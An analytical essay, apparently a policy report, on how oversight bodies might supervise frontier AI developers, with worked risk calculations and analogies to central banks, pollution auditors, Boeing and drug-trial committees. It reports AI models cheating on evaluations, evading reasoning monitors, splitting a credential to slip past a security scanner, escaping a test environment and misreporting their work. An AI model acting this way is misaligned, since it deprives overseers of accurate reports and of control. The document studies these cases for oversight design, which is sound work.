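In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that public officials do this kind of work with legal powers. Companies would be forbidden by law to train models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and interview employees at any level, as bank supervisors do. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release,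 require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a company's licence.

Supervisors could also see how a company uses AI models it hasn't released, an important advantage over a body that waits for a release decision. In the two months before the Hugging Face attack, a supervisor who visited OpenAI every week would have had several chances to ask about the agents' message board, but might have missed its importance, as OpenAI's own staff did.

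Wills acknowledges that developers could capture their supervisors, particularly since developers can offer much higher salaries. Supervisors might also use their discretion arbitrarily, expand into matters that other regulators handle better, or become a target for hackers who want the companies' secrets. He thinks careful design can keep these problems small enough for supervision to be worthwhile.

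Capture seems the hardest of these to prevent, because a lenient decision can look much like a sensible one. A ban on later jobs with a developer would help, as would having a second team examine the same question without seeing the first team's answer. The security problem is easier to reduce, because supervisors can work on the developer's computers, as METR does at Anthropic, and so don't need their own copies of its secrets.

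Wills suggests that governments can attract talented people despite lower pay by offering them a chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. Gailmard and Patty's model, in which discretion attracts people who care about outcomes, supports him. It also implies that an agency limited to writing reports would struggle to keep its best experts. The same would be true of a private oversight body with no real power.

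### Can a decision-maker's understanding be tested?

AI can now write much of a developer's safety case, so a coherent document no longer shows that anyone understands the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, stating that they understand the matter well enough to decide it and giving evidence.

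The statement covers the decision itself, why the decision-maker framed it that way, the AI system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. For each of these, the decision-maker must show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise it when new evidence appears. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. An oversight body could use an honest list to decide which experts to hire next.

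Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its software. This led them to change the system, its safety case and the description of what the decision-maker understood. They also applied the method to the much more uncertain argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They devised tests of understanding but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether people who pass would make better decisions.

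If a developer controlled the test of members' technical expertise, it could fail a cautious member or coach a friendly one to give the expected answers, even if the test were a good one. The body should therefore run the test itself and use the results to plan training and recruitment, without removing anyone for a low score.

A simple version would be to take the files on several old releases, remove one important test from each, and see how often the members notice. If they notice only one time in five, they are in much the same position as the board that understood one proposal in five, and should get more help before they approve another model.

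## How should the body decide when it cannot verify the risk?

An oversight body can have expert members, its own staff and a right to the developer's logs, and still not know how dangerous a model is. Sometimes the developer knows something the body doesn't. For instance, OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board well before the Hugging Face attack, and may never have told the safety committee. In other cases a danger is measurable but nobody has measured it, as when OpenAI didn't run its monitoring software on those agents. There are also questions that no current test can settle, however honest the developer is.

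These gaps call for different responses. If the developer is withholding facts, penalties for concealment and protection for employees who speak up can bring them out. If nobody has run a test, the body can order one and delay the release until it has the results. But if no good test exists, waiting for one might take years, so the body has to approve or refuse the release on evidence it knows is inadequate. It should first ask outside experts whether the question is really beyond current tests, because a developer that doesn't want to measure a risk may claim that it can't be measured.

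### What can current tests not settle?

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released the following month. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

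METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

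Running the same tasks again would not help much, because the figures differ in how METR counted the same behaviour. Cheating well takes skill, but it doesn't show whether Sol could have done the work honestly. METR could probably narrow the range by building tasks that are harder to cheat on. It concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for that ability. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion seems reasonable, but an oversight body that used it would be relying partly on the company that wanted the release.

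A second difficulty is that developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and this works less well for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the work would have been much harder without written reasoning. But OpenAI's own safety document for Astra says that the model's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring it than that of earlier models. In one test, Astra wrote less when OpenAI merely told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning.

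Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reported that Astra couldn't yet consistently hide its methods on harder problems, but was improving. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that progress in intelligence doesn't guarantee progress in alignment, or getting AI to act as people intend. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that in November 2026 OpenAI found Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, even better at evading monitoring of its methods in some tests. OpenAI is looking for other ways to monitor models, such as tracking their internal activity, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

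These limits make good behaviour hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from the fact that Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see, since a company that catches minor misconduct would probably also catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It thought an ordinary test before release could not rule this out, since evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. An oversight body that receives a clean result therefore has to consider whether the model behaves well or has learned to hide its misconduct, and the developer will naturally favour the first explanation.

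### How good does a test have to be?

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous, and a harmless model passes the safety test 90% of the time. If the harm would be 50 times the benefit of release, the body should approve only when the chance of danger is below 2%. It would therefore refuse an untested model, and should approve one that passes only if the pass lowers the chance of danger below 2%.

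Of 1,000 such models, 950 are harmless, and 855 of those pass. If the test catches 80% of the 50 dangerous models, the other 10 pass. A model that passes then has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or 1.2%. If the test catches only 40%, 30 dangerous models pass, and the chance is 30 in 885, or 3.4%.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass | Body that puts harm at 50 times the benefit | Body that puts harm at 100 times the benefit |
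|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | Approves | Approves |
| 80% | 1.2% | Approves | Refuses |
| 65% | 2.0% | Close to indifferent | Refuses |
| 40% | 3.4% | Refuses | Refuses |

The body that puts the harm at 50 times the benefit needs a test that catches at least 65% of dangerous models, and the more cautious body needs one that catches at least 83%. Both may be unable to check whether a test catches that many, because that would require trying it on a collection of frontier models that turned out to be dangerous, and nobody has one.

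The developer could deliberately train dangerous models in a sealed environment and test whether people who don't know which they are can pick them out. If the test caught seven out of seven, the body could be fairly confident that the detection rate was above 65%, since a test with that rate would catch all seven less than 5% of the time. A more cautious body would want to see sixteen out of sixteen. But a danger planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so even a perfect score could overstate how good the test is.

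The body doesn't need to know the exact detection rate. If it thinks the rate is either 80% or 40%, it can use the average, weighted by its confidence in each. With a 2% limit, it should approve if it is at least 63% confident in the higher figure. This is enough for a single release, but a poor test raises the risk of every approval, and that risk adds up over many releases. After twenty approvals, the chance of having approved at least one dangerous model is about 21% if the rate is 80%, and 50% if it is 40%. A body that expects to review many models should therefore spend a good part of its budget on checking the test.

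The initial 5% is also a guess. If the body started from 2.5%, a pass on the weak test would leave a 1.7% chance of danger, and it would approve. So a developer can get its model released by persuading members that danger is rare, without improving the test. Members should write down their starting estimate before they see any results, so that the results can't influence it.

### Who has to prove what?

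A body that can't measure the risk well still needs a rule for deciding. The table compares several rules for the same 1,000 models, using the weak test that catches 40% of dangerous ones. The figures for the last four rules depend on further invented assumptions.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Harmless models refused |
|---|---|---|
| The body must show that a model is probably dangerous | 50 | 0 |
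| The developer must show that the risk is below 2% | 0 | 950 |
| Release every model that passes the test | 30 | 95 |
| Require a safety case with a second kind of evidence | 15 | 181 |
| Begin with a limited release | 15, plus 15 for a short time | 95 |
| Keep a margin below the danger threshold | 10 | 380 |
| Spot-check the developer's file | 25 | 95 |

A body with a 2% limit treats releasing one dangerous model as about as bad as refusing 50 harmless ones. By that measure, the safety case, the limited release and the margin each do slightly better than refusing everything, but small changes in the assumptions would reverse this.

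#### The burden of proof

The first two rows show how much the burden of proof matters when tests are poor. A model that fails the weaker test still has only a 17% chance of being dangerous, so a body that had to prove danger could never block anything. If the developer has to prove safety, nothing gets released, because a model that passes still has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. With the better test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, a body that required developers to prove safety would approve 10 dangerous models and refuse 95 harmless ones.

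When its monitoring software raises a serious alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is a sensible default when a pause may last only an afternoon. But the same default could delay the release of a whole model by months.

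The burden of proof also means little without a standard for meeting it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but the plan doesn't yet specify the threshold or what counts as passing.

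#### The safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so a case for a chatbot wouldn't cover the same model with access to a company's servers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so someone must still decide what risk is acceptable.

The table is based on a safety case that adds a second kind of evidence, such as proof that the safeguards would hold even if the model misbehaved. If the second kind of evidence catches half of the dangerous models that passed the first test, and wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless ones, the remaining risk is 1.9% and the body can approve. But if both kinds of evidence tend to miss the same dangerous models, the second may catch nothing. The risk is then about 3.8%, slightly higher than without it, because the extra requirement has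 removed only harmless models.

Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for such weaknesses in the simplifications that any safety argument contains. Decision-makers would identify these simplifications, which aren't strictly true, and judge whether each is true enough for the decision. For example, an argument might assume that the dangerous models a developer trains on purpose resemble those that arise by accident. A body could require the developer to list its simplifications and say what would happen if each were wrong.

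#### Limited release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use by staff of an unreleased model, which could work alone for very long periods, revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. When a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, for example, the model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled it later. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring that covers whole series of actions. It then replayed some of the earlier situations, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI judged the misconduct they still missed to be minor and restored limited access.

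In the table, the trial release has a tenth of the benefit and harm of a full release and exposes half of the dangerous models that passed the test, which lowers the remaining risk to 1.7%. Counting the harm done during the trial, the arrangement is worthwhile only if the trial exposes at least about 47% of those models, so the assumed 50% leaves little room for error.

A trial also works only if the developer can undo its effects. OpenAI had told its model to post the results of a programming contest only on an internal channel, but the model found a way out of its test environment and posted them publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set records. Nobody was harmed, but OpenAI could not have recalled a weapon design either.

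The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'* reports that David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for twelve launches, resigned over the company's approach. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote. He wants safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. His objection is strongest where the first failure could be catastrophic, and weaker for the many failures that take a few hours to repair. A body could allow trials where failures would be repairable and demand proof of safety beforehand where they could be catastrophic, though it would have to guess which kind a new model might produce.

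#### Margins and spot checks

A margin requires the developer to act before its model reaches the danger threshold, in case the test underestimates the model. Under the table's assumptions, a margin raises the share of dangerous models caught from 40% to 80%, but also raises the share of harmless models refused from 10% to 40%.

The margin might have to be wide, since METR's highest estimate for Sol was about 24 times its lowest. To allow for an error of that size, a body worried about models with a time horizon of 240 hours would have to act at 10 hours. If time horizons doubled every four months, it would stop models about a year and a half early.

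Spot checks help uncover facts the developer is hiding. The table assumes that 10 of the 30 dangerous models passed only because the developer left something out, and that checks uncover half of these cases. The remaining risk is 2.8%, so a body with a 2% limit would still refuse, because most of the danger is unknown to the developer too. Random checks are also better at finding sloppiness than at finding one important omission. If a body checks 20 of the 200 claims in a file, it has a 66% chance of finding at least one of ten false claims, but only a 10% chance of finding the one that matters. It should check the claims the argument depends on most and choose the rest at random.

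### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases before training continues

Most of these rules apply when a developer wants to release a model, but the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

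According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documents would cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from a different team would then look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. A head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. If someone discovered a new flaw that undermined the case, OpenAI would have to be ready to pause every run that depended on it.

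The dissent may be the most useful part for an oversight body. Directors with ten hours a month would struggle to find the weak points in a long technical argument, but they could read the dissent and ask whether the team had answered it well. Bu reports that internal overseers such as the Safety and Security Committee would have access to the documents, and that auditors would have enough access to check them. The committee would therefore learn about a risky run before anyone asked it to approve a release.

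The three leaders' vetoes are weaker safeguards than they seem, because the leaders work under the same chief executive and probably hold shares in the same company, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, as he wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He welcomed the proposal but doubted that even all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the attempt was blocked.

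By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases. During training it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet fully trust its models' alignment. This makes the argument easier to check, since OpenAI can have its strongest models try to reach the internet from a sealed system and see whether any succeed, while nobody can prove that a model isn't inclined to escape. The result is less reassuring about the next model, which may be better at escaping than those tested. OpenAI wrote only that its decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so a safety case can apparently go ahead without the committee's approval.

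### What could outside reviewers confirm?

If an oversight body can't check a safety case itself, it can ask outsiders to. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and these reviews give some idea of what an outsider can establish.

In 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and agreed. Its view depended on certain assumptions, which it had asked Anthropic to confirm on a checklist. In its full review, METR (2025) explains that it could not publish Anthropic's answers. Readers therefore can't judge the answers, even though METR accepted Anthropic's argument partly because of them.

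METR (2026) found a partial remedy when it later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw everything Anthropic had redacted. It assessed the five redactions, including whether any affected its disagreements with Anthropic, and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Readers still couldn't check these conclusions, but they could see which ones they were taking on trust.

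METR didn't always agree with developers, even when it had good access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR found problems with the sample size and with the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

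METR's criticism did not imply that the risk was high, so a body that had to prove danger could not have acted on it. The criticism would have been good grounds for refusal if the developer had been required to prove safety. An agreement with the developer could settle this in advance. For example, whenever a reviewer finds that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, the agreement could suspend the release until the developer has answered.

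Reviewers' independence can be fragile even when nobody takes advantage of that. For the review of Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". More recent agreements are better in some respects. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four groups that began assessments at OpenAI in November 2026, can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something its employees said.

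METR could draw firmer conclusions when it assessed whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that broader analysis and deeper access had let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It considered regular assessments of a company much more promising for this kind of danger than reviewing a single model at launch. An oversight body could commission such an assessment every few months, so it would have fairly recent evidence whenever the developer brought it a decision.

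But the body has to ask for an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request one for the company's August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Will such a body simply block everything, or approve everything?

A critic might say that a body in this position is no better than a fixed rule. In the worked example, a body with a 2% limit and a weak test refuses every model, and a body with a 4% limit approves every model that passes the test. A sentence in the developer's policy could replace either body. Garfagnini and colleagues' result for a body with no information of its own also supports this objection.

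But most bodies will know something about the risk. Mowshowitz recounts how OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Current tests can therefore distinguish between some models, and a body using them might have approved the predecessor and refused Astra. This is only a partial answer, because Astra misbehaved where people could see it, and a model that hid the same faults would have tested as well as its predecessor, or better.

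The body can also approve the model with limits on who may use it or what it can reach. In the example, the possible harm is 50 times the benefit, and a 3.4% chance of danger would be acceptable only if the harm were less than about 29 times the benefit. The limits would therefore have to reduce the harm by about 41%, or by about 53% if they also removed a fifth of the benefit. That may be realistic when the danger comes from criminals among the customers, because the developer can check who its customers are. It is less realistic when the danger comes from the model itself, and the body may find the reduction in harm as hard to verify as the original risk.

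A refusal can also improve the evidence if the body explains what would change its mind. For example, it could promise to approve the model if the developer's test finds seven out of seven planted dangers. The developer would then have a reason to build a better test, rather than just to challenge the refusal in court. This won't work if nobody knows how to build the test.

The objection therefore holds in the hardest cases, where even a limited release could be disastrous and all the evidence has the same blind spot. A body that judges the harm from a dangerous model to be 100 times the benefit of a safe one needs a test that catches 83% of dangerous models. If the best available test catches 70%, the body will refuse every model until a better test exists, and by its own standard it will be right to. If it released every model that passed, 15 of the 870 releases would be dangerous, and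 those 15 would do as much harm as 1,500 safe releases do good. A developer that couldn't accept years of refusals should ask all prospective members what detection rate they would require before it chooses them.

Members may also refuse a model because nobody will blame them for the lost benefits, or approve one under pressure from a launch date. Publishing their estimates with each decision would make both easier to spot. The body would state how likely it thought the model was to be dangerous before testing, what share of dangerous models it expected the test to catch, and the highest risk it would accept. If it refused a model at an estimated risk of 1.2% after approving a similar one at 3.4%, it would have to explain the difference.

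## What do similar arrangements in other fields show?

The safety bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new and too secretive to show whether outside overseers make better decisions. Other fields offer more evidence. Economists have compared dozens of central banks, researchers have run an experiment on pollution auditors, and investigators have examined what went wrong when Boeing's employees certified their own company's aircraft. In drug trials and on Meta's Oversight Board, outsiders see a company's private information and sometimes tell it to stop.

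### Independent central banks and low inflation

Rogoff's case for a strict central banker implies that a country with one should have lower inflation but larger swings in employment, because she responds less to shocks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen OECD countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and more than 7% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain.

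Contrary to expectation, Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control of central banks affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Independence may have prevented some of the swings that politicians cause, for instance by stimulating the economy before elections, and this could have offset the harm from a strict banker's rigidity. But the study covered only sixteen countries, so it could easily have missed a moderate harm.

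Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where the head of the central bank changed more often. A government that replaces the governor every year evidently controls the bank, whatever the law says. Anyone judging an AI oversight body should therefore read its charter and also count how many members have left early.

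Many countries later made their central banks more independent. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counted no emerging or developing economies with strong independence in the 1980s and fifteen in 2003, while the number with weak independence fell from 32 to 6. According to the paper, independence was much more important in explaining the fall in inflation in these economies than in advanced ones. But the 2003 count includes nineteen more countries, and inflation was also falling in much of the world for other reasons.

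Adam Posen doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. He thought the financial groups that defend independence may also have brought about low inflation, so the same country might have had it under a different law. Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that the studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation. It also questions how researchers turn legal clauses into numerical scores and objects that they mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, in which central banks perform quite differently.

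In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled the results of dozens of studies. They found that published results were skewed toward the expected finding, but that central bank independence was still associated with lower inflation after they corrected for this. Their correction doesn't answer Posen's objection, because public hostility to inflation, rather than the law, could explain the result in every study. The same problem would arise with AI developers. A company with cautious founders might set up a strong oversight body and also release its models carefully, and observers would credit the body for the careful releases.

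Recent events in the United States tested how well legal protection holds. A president can dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only for cause, and none had tried until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. She denied wrongdoing and sued. Lower courts blocked the dismissal, and the Supreme Court let her stay while it considered the case, so she kept voting on interest rates. In January 2026, the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had threatened to prosecute him over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring him over interest rates.

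Cook's protection was useful even before any final ruling because she kept her vote during the dispute. A contract for an AI oversight body could state that a member stays in office until a court decides whether there was cause to remove her. It could also limit "cause" to misconduct in the job, so that nobody has a reason to search her past for grounds to dismiss her. A threat of prosecution can still put pressure on a member whose seat is secure.

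The evidence on central banks may be of limited use for AI because researchers could compare many countries over decades, but only two frontier developers have bodies of the kind discussed here.

### Who pays the auditor?

Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the factories used to choose and pay. An auditor who reported illegal emissions risked losing the next contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested a different arrangement.

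The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers returned to some factories without warning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. This modest improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits.

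Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. Finding more honest auditors was therefore not essential, since many existing ones told the truth when doing so no longer lost them business.

An AI oversight body could copy this by having developers pay into a fund that the body uses to hire assessors. Suppose an assessor who wrongly clears a model can expect a further contract worth $1 million in profit, and a second team repeats one assessment in five. If the second team always detects a false clearance, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make false clearances unprofitable. If the next contract doesn't depend on the result, even a small penalty is enough. METR takes no fee from AI companies, but Anthropic still chose it as an assessor.

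The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements are also harder to use in AI. Two engineers who put the same instrument in a chimney should get similar readings, whereas METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating. If two assessors disagreed that widely, the body couldn't tell whether either had been dishonest. It would have to set the method beforehand, or check the logs and calculations behind each answer.

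Random assignment also needs enough qualified assessors to choose from. Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could penalise or close a factory, so honest reports gave factories a reason to cut pollution. A developer has less to fear from an honest report if the body receiving it cannot penalise it or restrict its work.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA relies on manufacturers for some of this work, under a programme that Congress requires, according to Good Morning America. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives examine designs on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them and decides whether they get promoted.

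The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

In a flight simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS switching on unexpectedly, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the simulator result from the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. In 2016, an authorised representative also raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS, including that it might switch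 on repeatedly. Business Jet Traveler reported that the representative didn't pass these concerns to the FAA and that Boeing didn't adequately change the design in response.

*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) summarises the House Transportation Committee's final report, which blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it may reflect their wish for tighter regulation. But an international team of aviation authorities had already found in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented the MCAS flight-control system as a complete function, and that the FAA had seen pieces of it without understanding what they did together.

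The FAA could have withheld approval of the MAX until Boeing fixed MCAS, a power no AI oversight body clearly has over every release. It didn't, because the people who knew enough to object worked for Boeing. An outside body that relies on an AI company's internal safety panel could fail in the same way. Requiring those Boeing employees to report serious concerns directly to the FAA would have helped, provided they could do so without risking their careers.

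Boeing had also broadly satisfied the certification rules. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model even if it meets all the company's thresholds. This is an advantage, because a body without that power would have to approve a model that, like the MAX, was compliant but unsafe.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA now has to approve manufacturers' choices of representatives and assign them advisers from its own staff. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with the representatives' work. When a manufacturer introduces a new safety-critical feature, the FAA must check the assumptions behind it, including those about how pilots will react, before delegating the rest of the review. Representatives still work for the manufacturer, and in February 2024 an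 expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities to retaliate against them, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

In 2019 the FAA took over the final inspection of each new Boeing 737 MAX. In September 2025 it gave part of that work back, and Boeing and FAA inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own on similar aircraft. An AI oversight body that relied on a developer's testers could make the same kind of comparison by having its own staff run every second test.

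Delegation itself may not have been the mistake. Between February 2009 and April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a US airline, while manufacturers did much of the certification work. But the FAA was regulating a mature technology and could learn from a very large number of flights. Delegating judgements about frontier AI to a developer's employees is probably riskier, because the outside body has less experience of its own to check those judgements against.

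### Committees that see a drug trial's secret results

In many large drug trials, neither the patients, their doctors, nor the company paying for the trial knows who is getting the new drug. If the company knew, it might change the trial or leak early results to investors. A small independent committee, usually of doctors and at least one statistician, therefore checks the results during the trial in case the drug is killing people. It can recommend stopping if the drug is harmful, if it clearly works, or if the trial has little chance of showing anything, but the company makes the final decision.

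The committee must avoid mistaking chance for a real effect. If it applies the usual 5% standard of statistical significance at five points during a trial, it has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once even if the drug does nothing. Committees therefore usually agree on stricter limits before they see any results. For a trial with five looks at the data, one common rule requires a difference at the first look that chance would produce only about five times in a million, and relaxes the standard to about 4% by the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping a harmful drug, since continuing would expose more patients to it.

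Trials are rarely stopped early because a drug works. Montori and colleagues (2005) found that trials stopped early for benefit made up 0.5% of those in leading medical journals in the early 1990s and 1.2% in the early 2000s. These figures exclude trials stopped for harm or futility, and journals may prefer to publish dramatic successes. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that ran to completion. The trials stopped early reported larger benefits on average. Where the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by 20%, the typical trial stopped early would have reported a cut of about 43%. A committee that stops a trial at the first impressive result is likely to be acting on a benefit exaggerated by chance, and an oversight body that approves an AI model on its first good test result runs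 the same risk.

Companies have sometimes followed a committee's advice at great cost. In December 2006, Pfizer was testing a heart drug, torcetrapib, on about 15,000 patients and had spent about $800 million developing it. The committee monitoring the trial found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping. Pfizer abandoned the drug within a day. It's hard to say how typical this is, because committees usually give their advice in confidence and a company that rejected it would have little reason to say so.

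Pfizer had good reasons to follow advice that didn't legally bind it. If it had continued the trial, doctors could have withdrawn their patients, families could have sued over later deaths, and regulators would eventually have seen the same figures. Committees can also take their concerns outside the company. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and US health agencies that the figures might be out of date, and one of the agencies made the concern public. Within days AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%, even though the committee had no power to block the vaccine.

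An AI developer could let a committee track a model's dangerous abilities during training and see the test results before the managers responsible for the launch do. The developer and the committee would agree beforehand which results should trigger a pause. This would be most useful if a regulator later saw the committee's advice, since a developer that ignored it would have to explain why.

Committees that monitor drug trials have the advantage of a comparison group. Pfizer's committee could compare deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with deaths among similar patients who weren't. An AI developer could perhaps compare ordinary misuse among customers with and without a new model, but such a trial couldn't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Drug companies usually appoint and pay the committee members, so the arrangement depends heavily on the members' professional reputations and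 on the regulators who read the final results.

### Meta's Oversight Board: binding rulings and advice

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over its users' data and over hate speech against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board took its first cases in October 2020 and now has about twenty members from around the world. They hear appeals from users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as well as cases that Meta refers to them.

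Meta has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, unless doing so could break the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta has sixty days to answer a recommendation, but may reject it.

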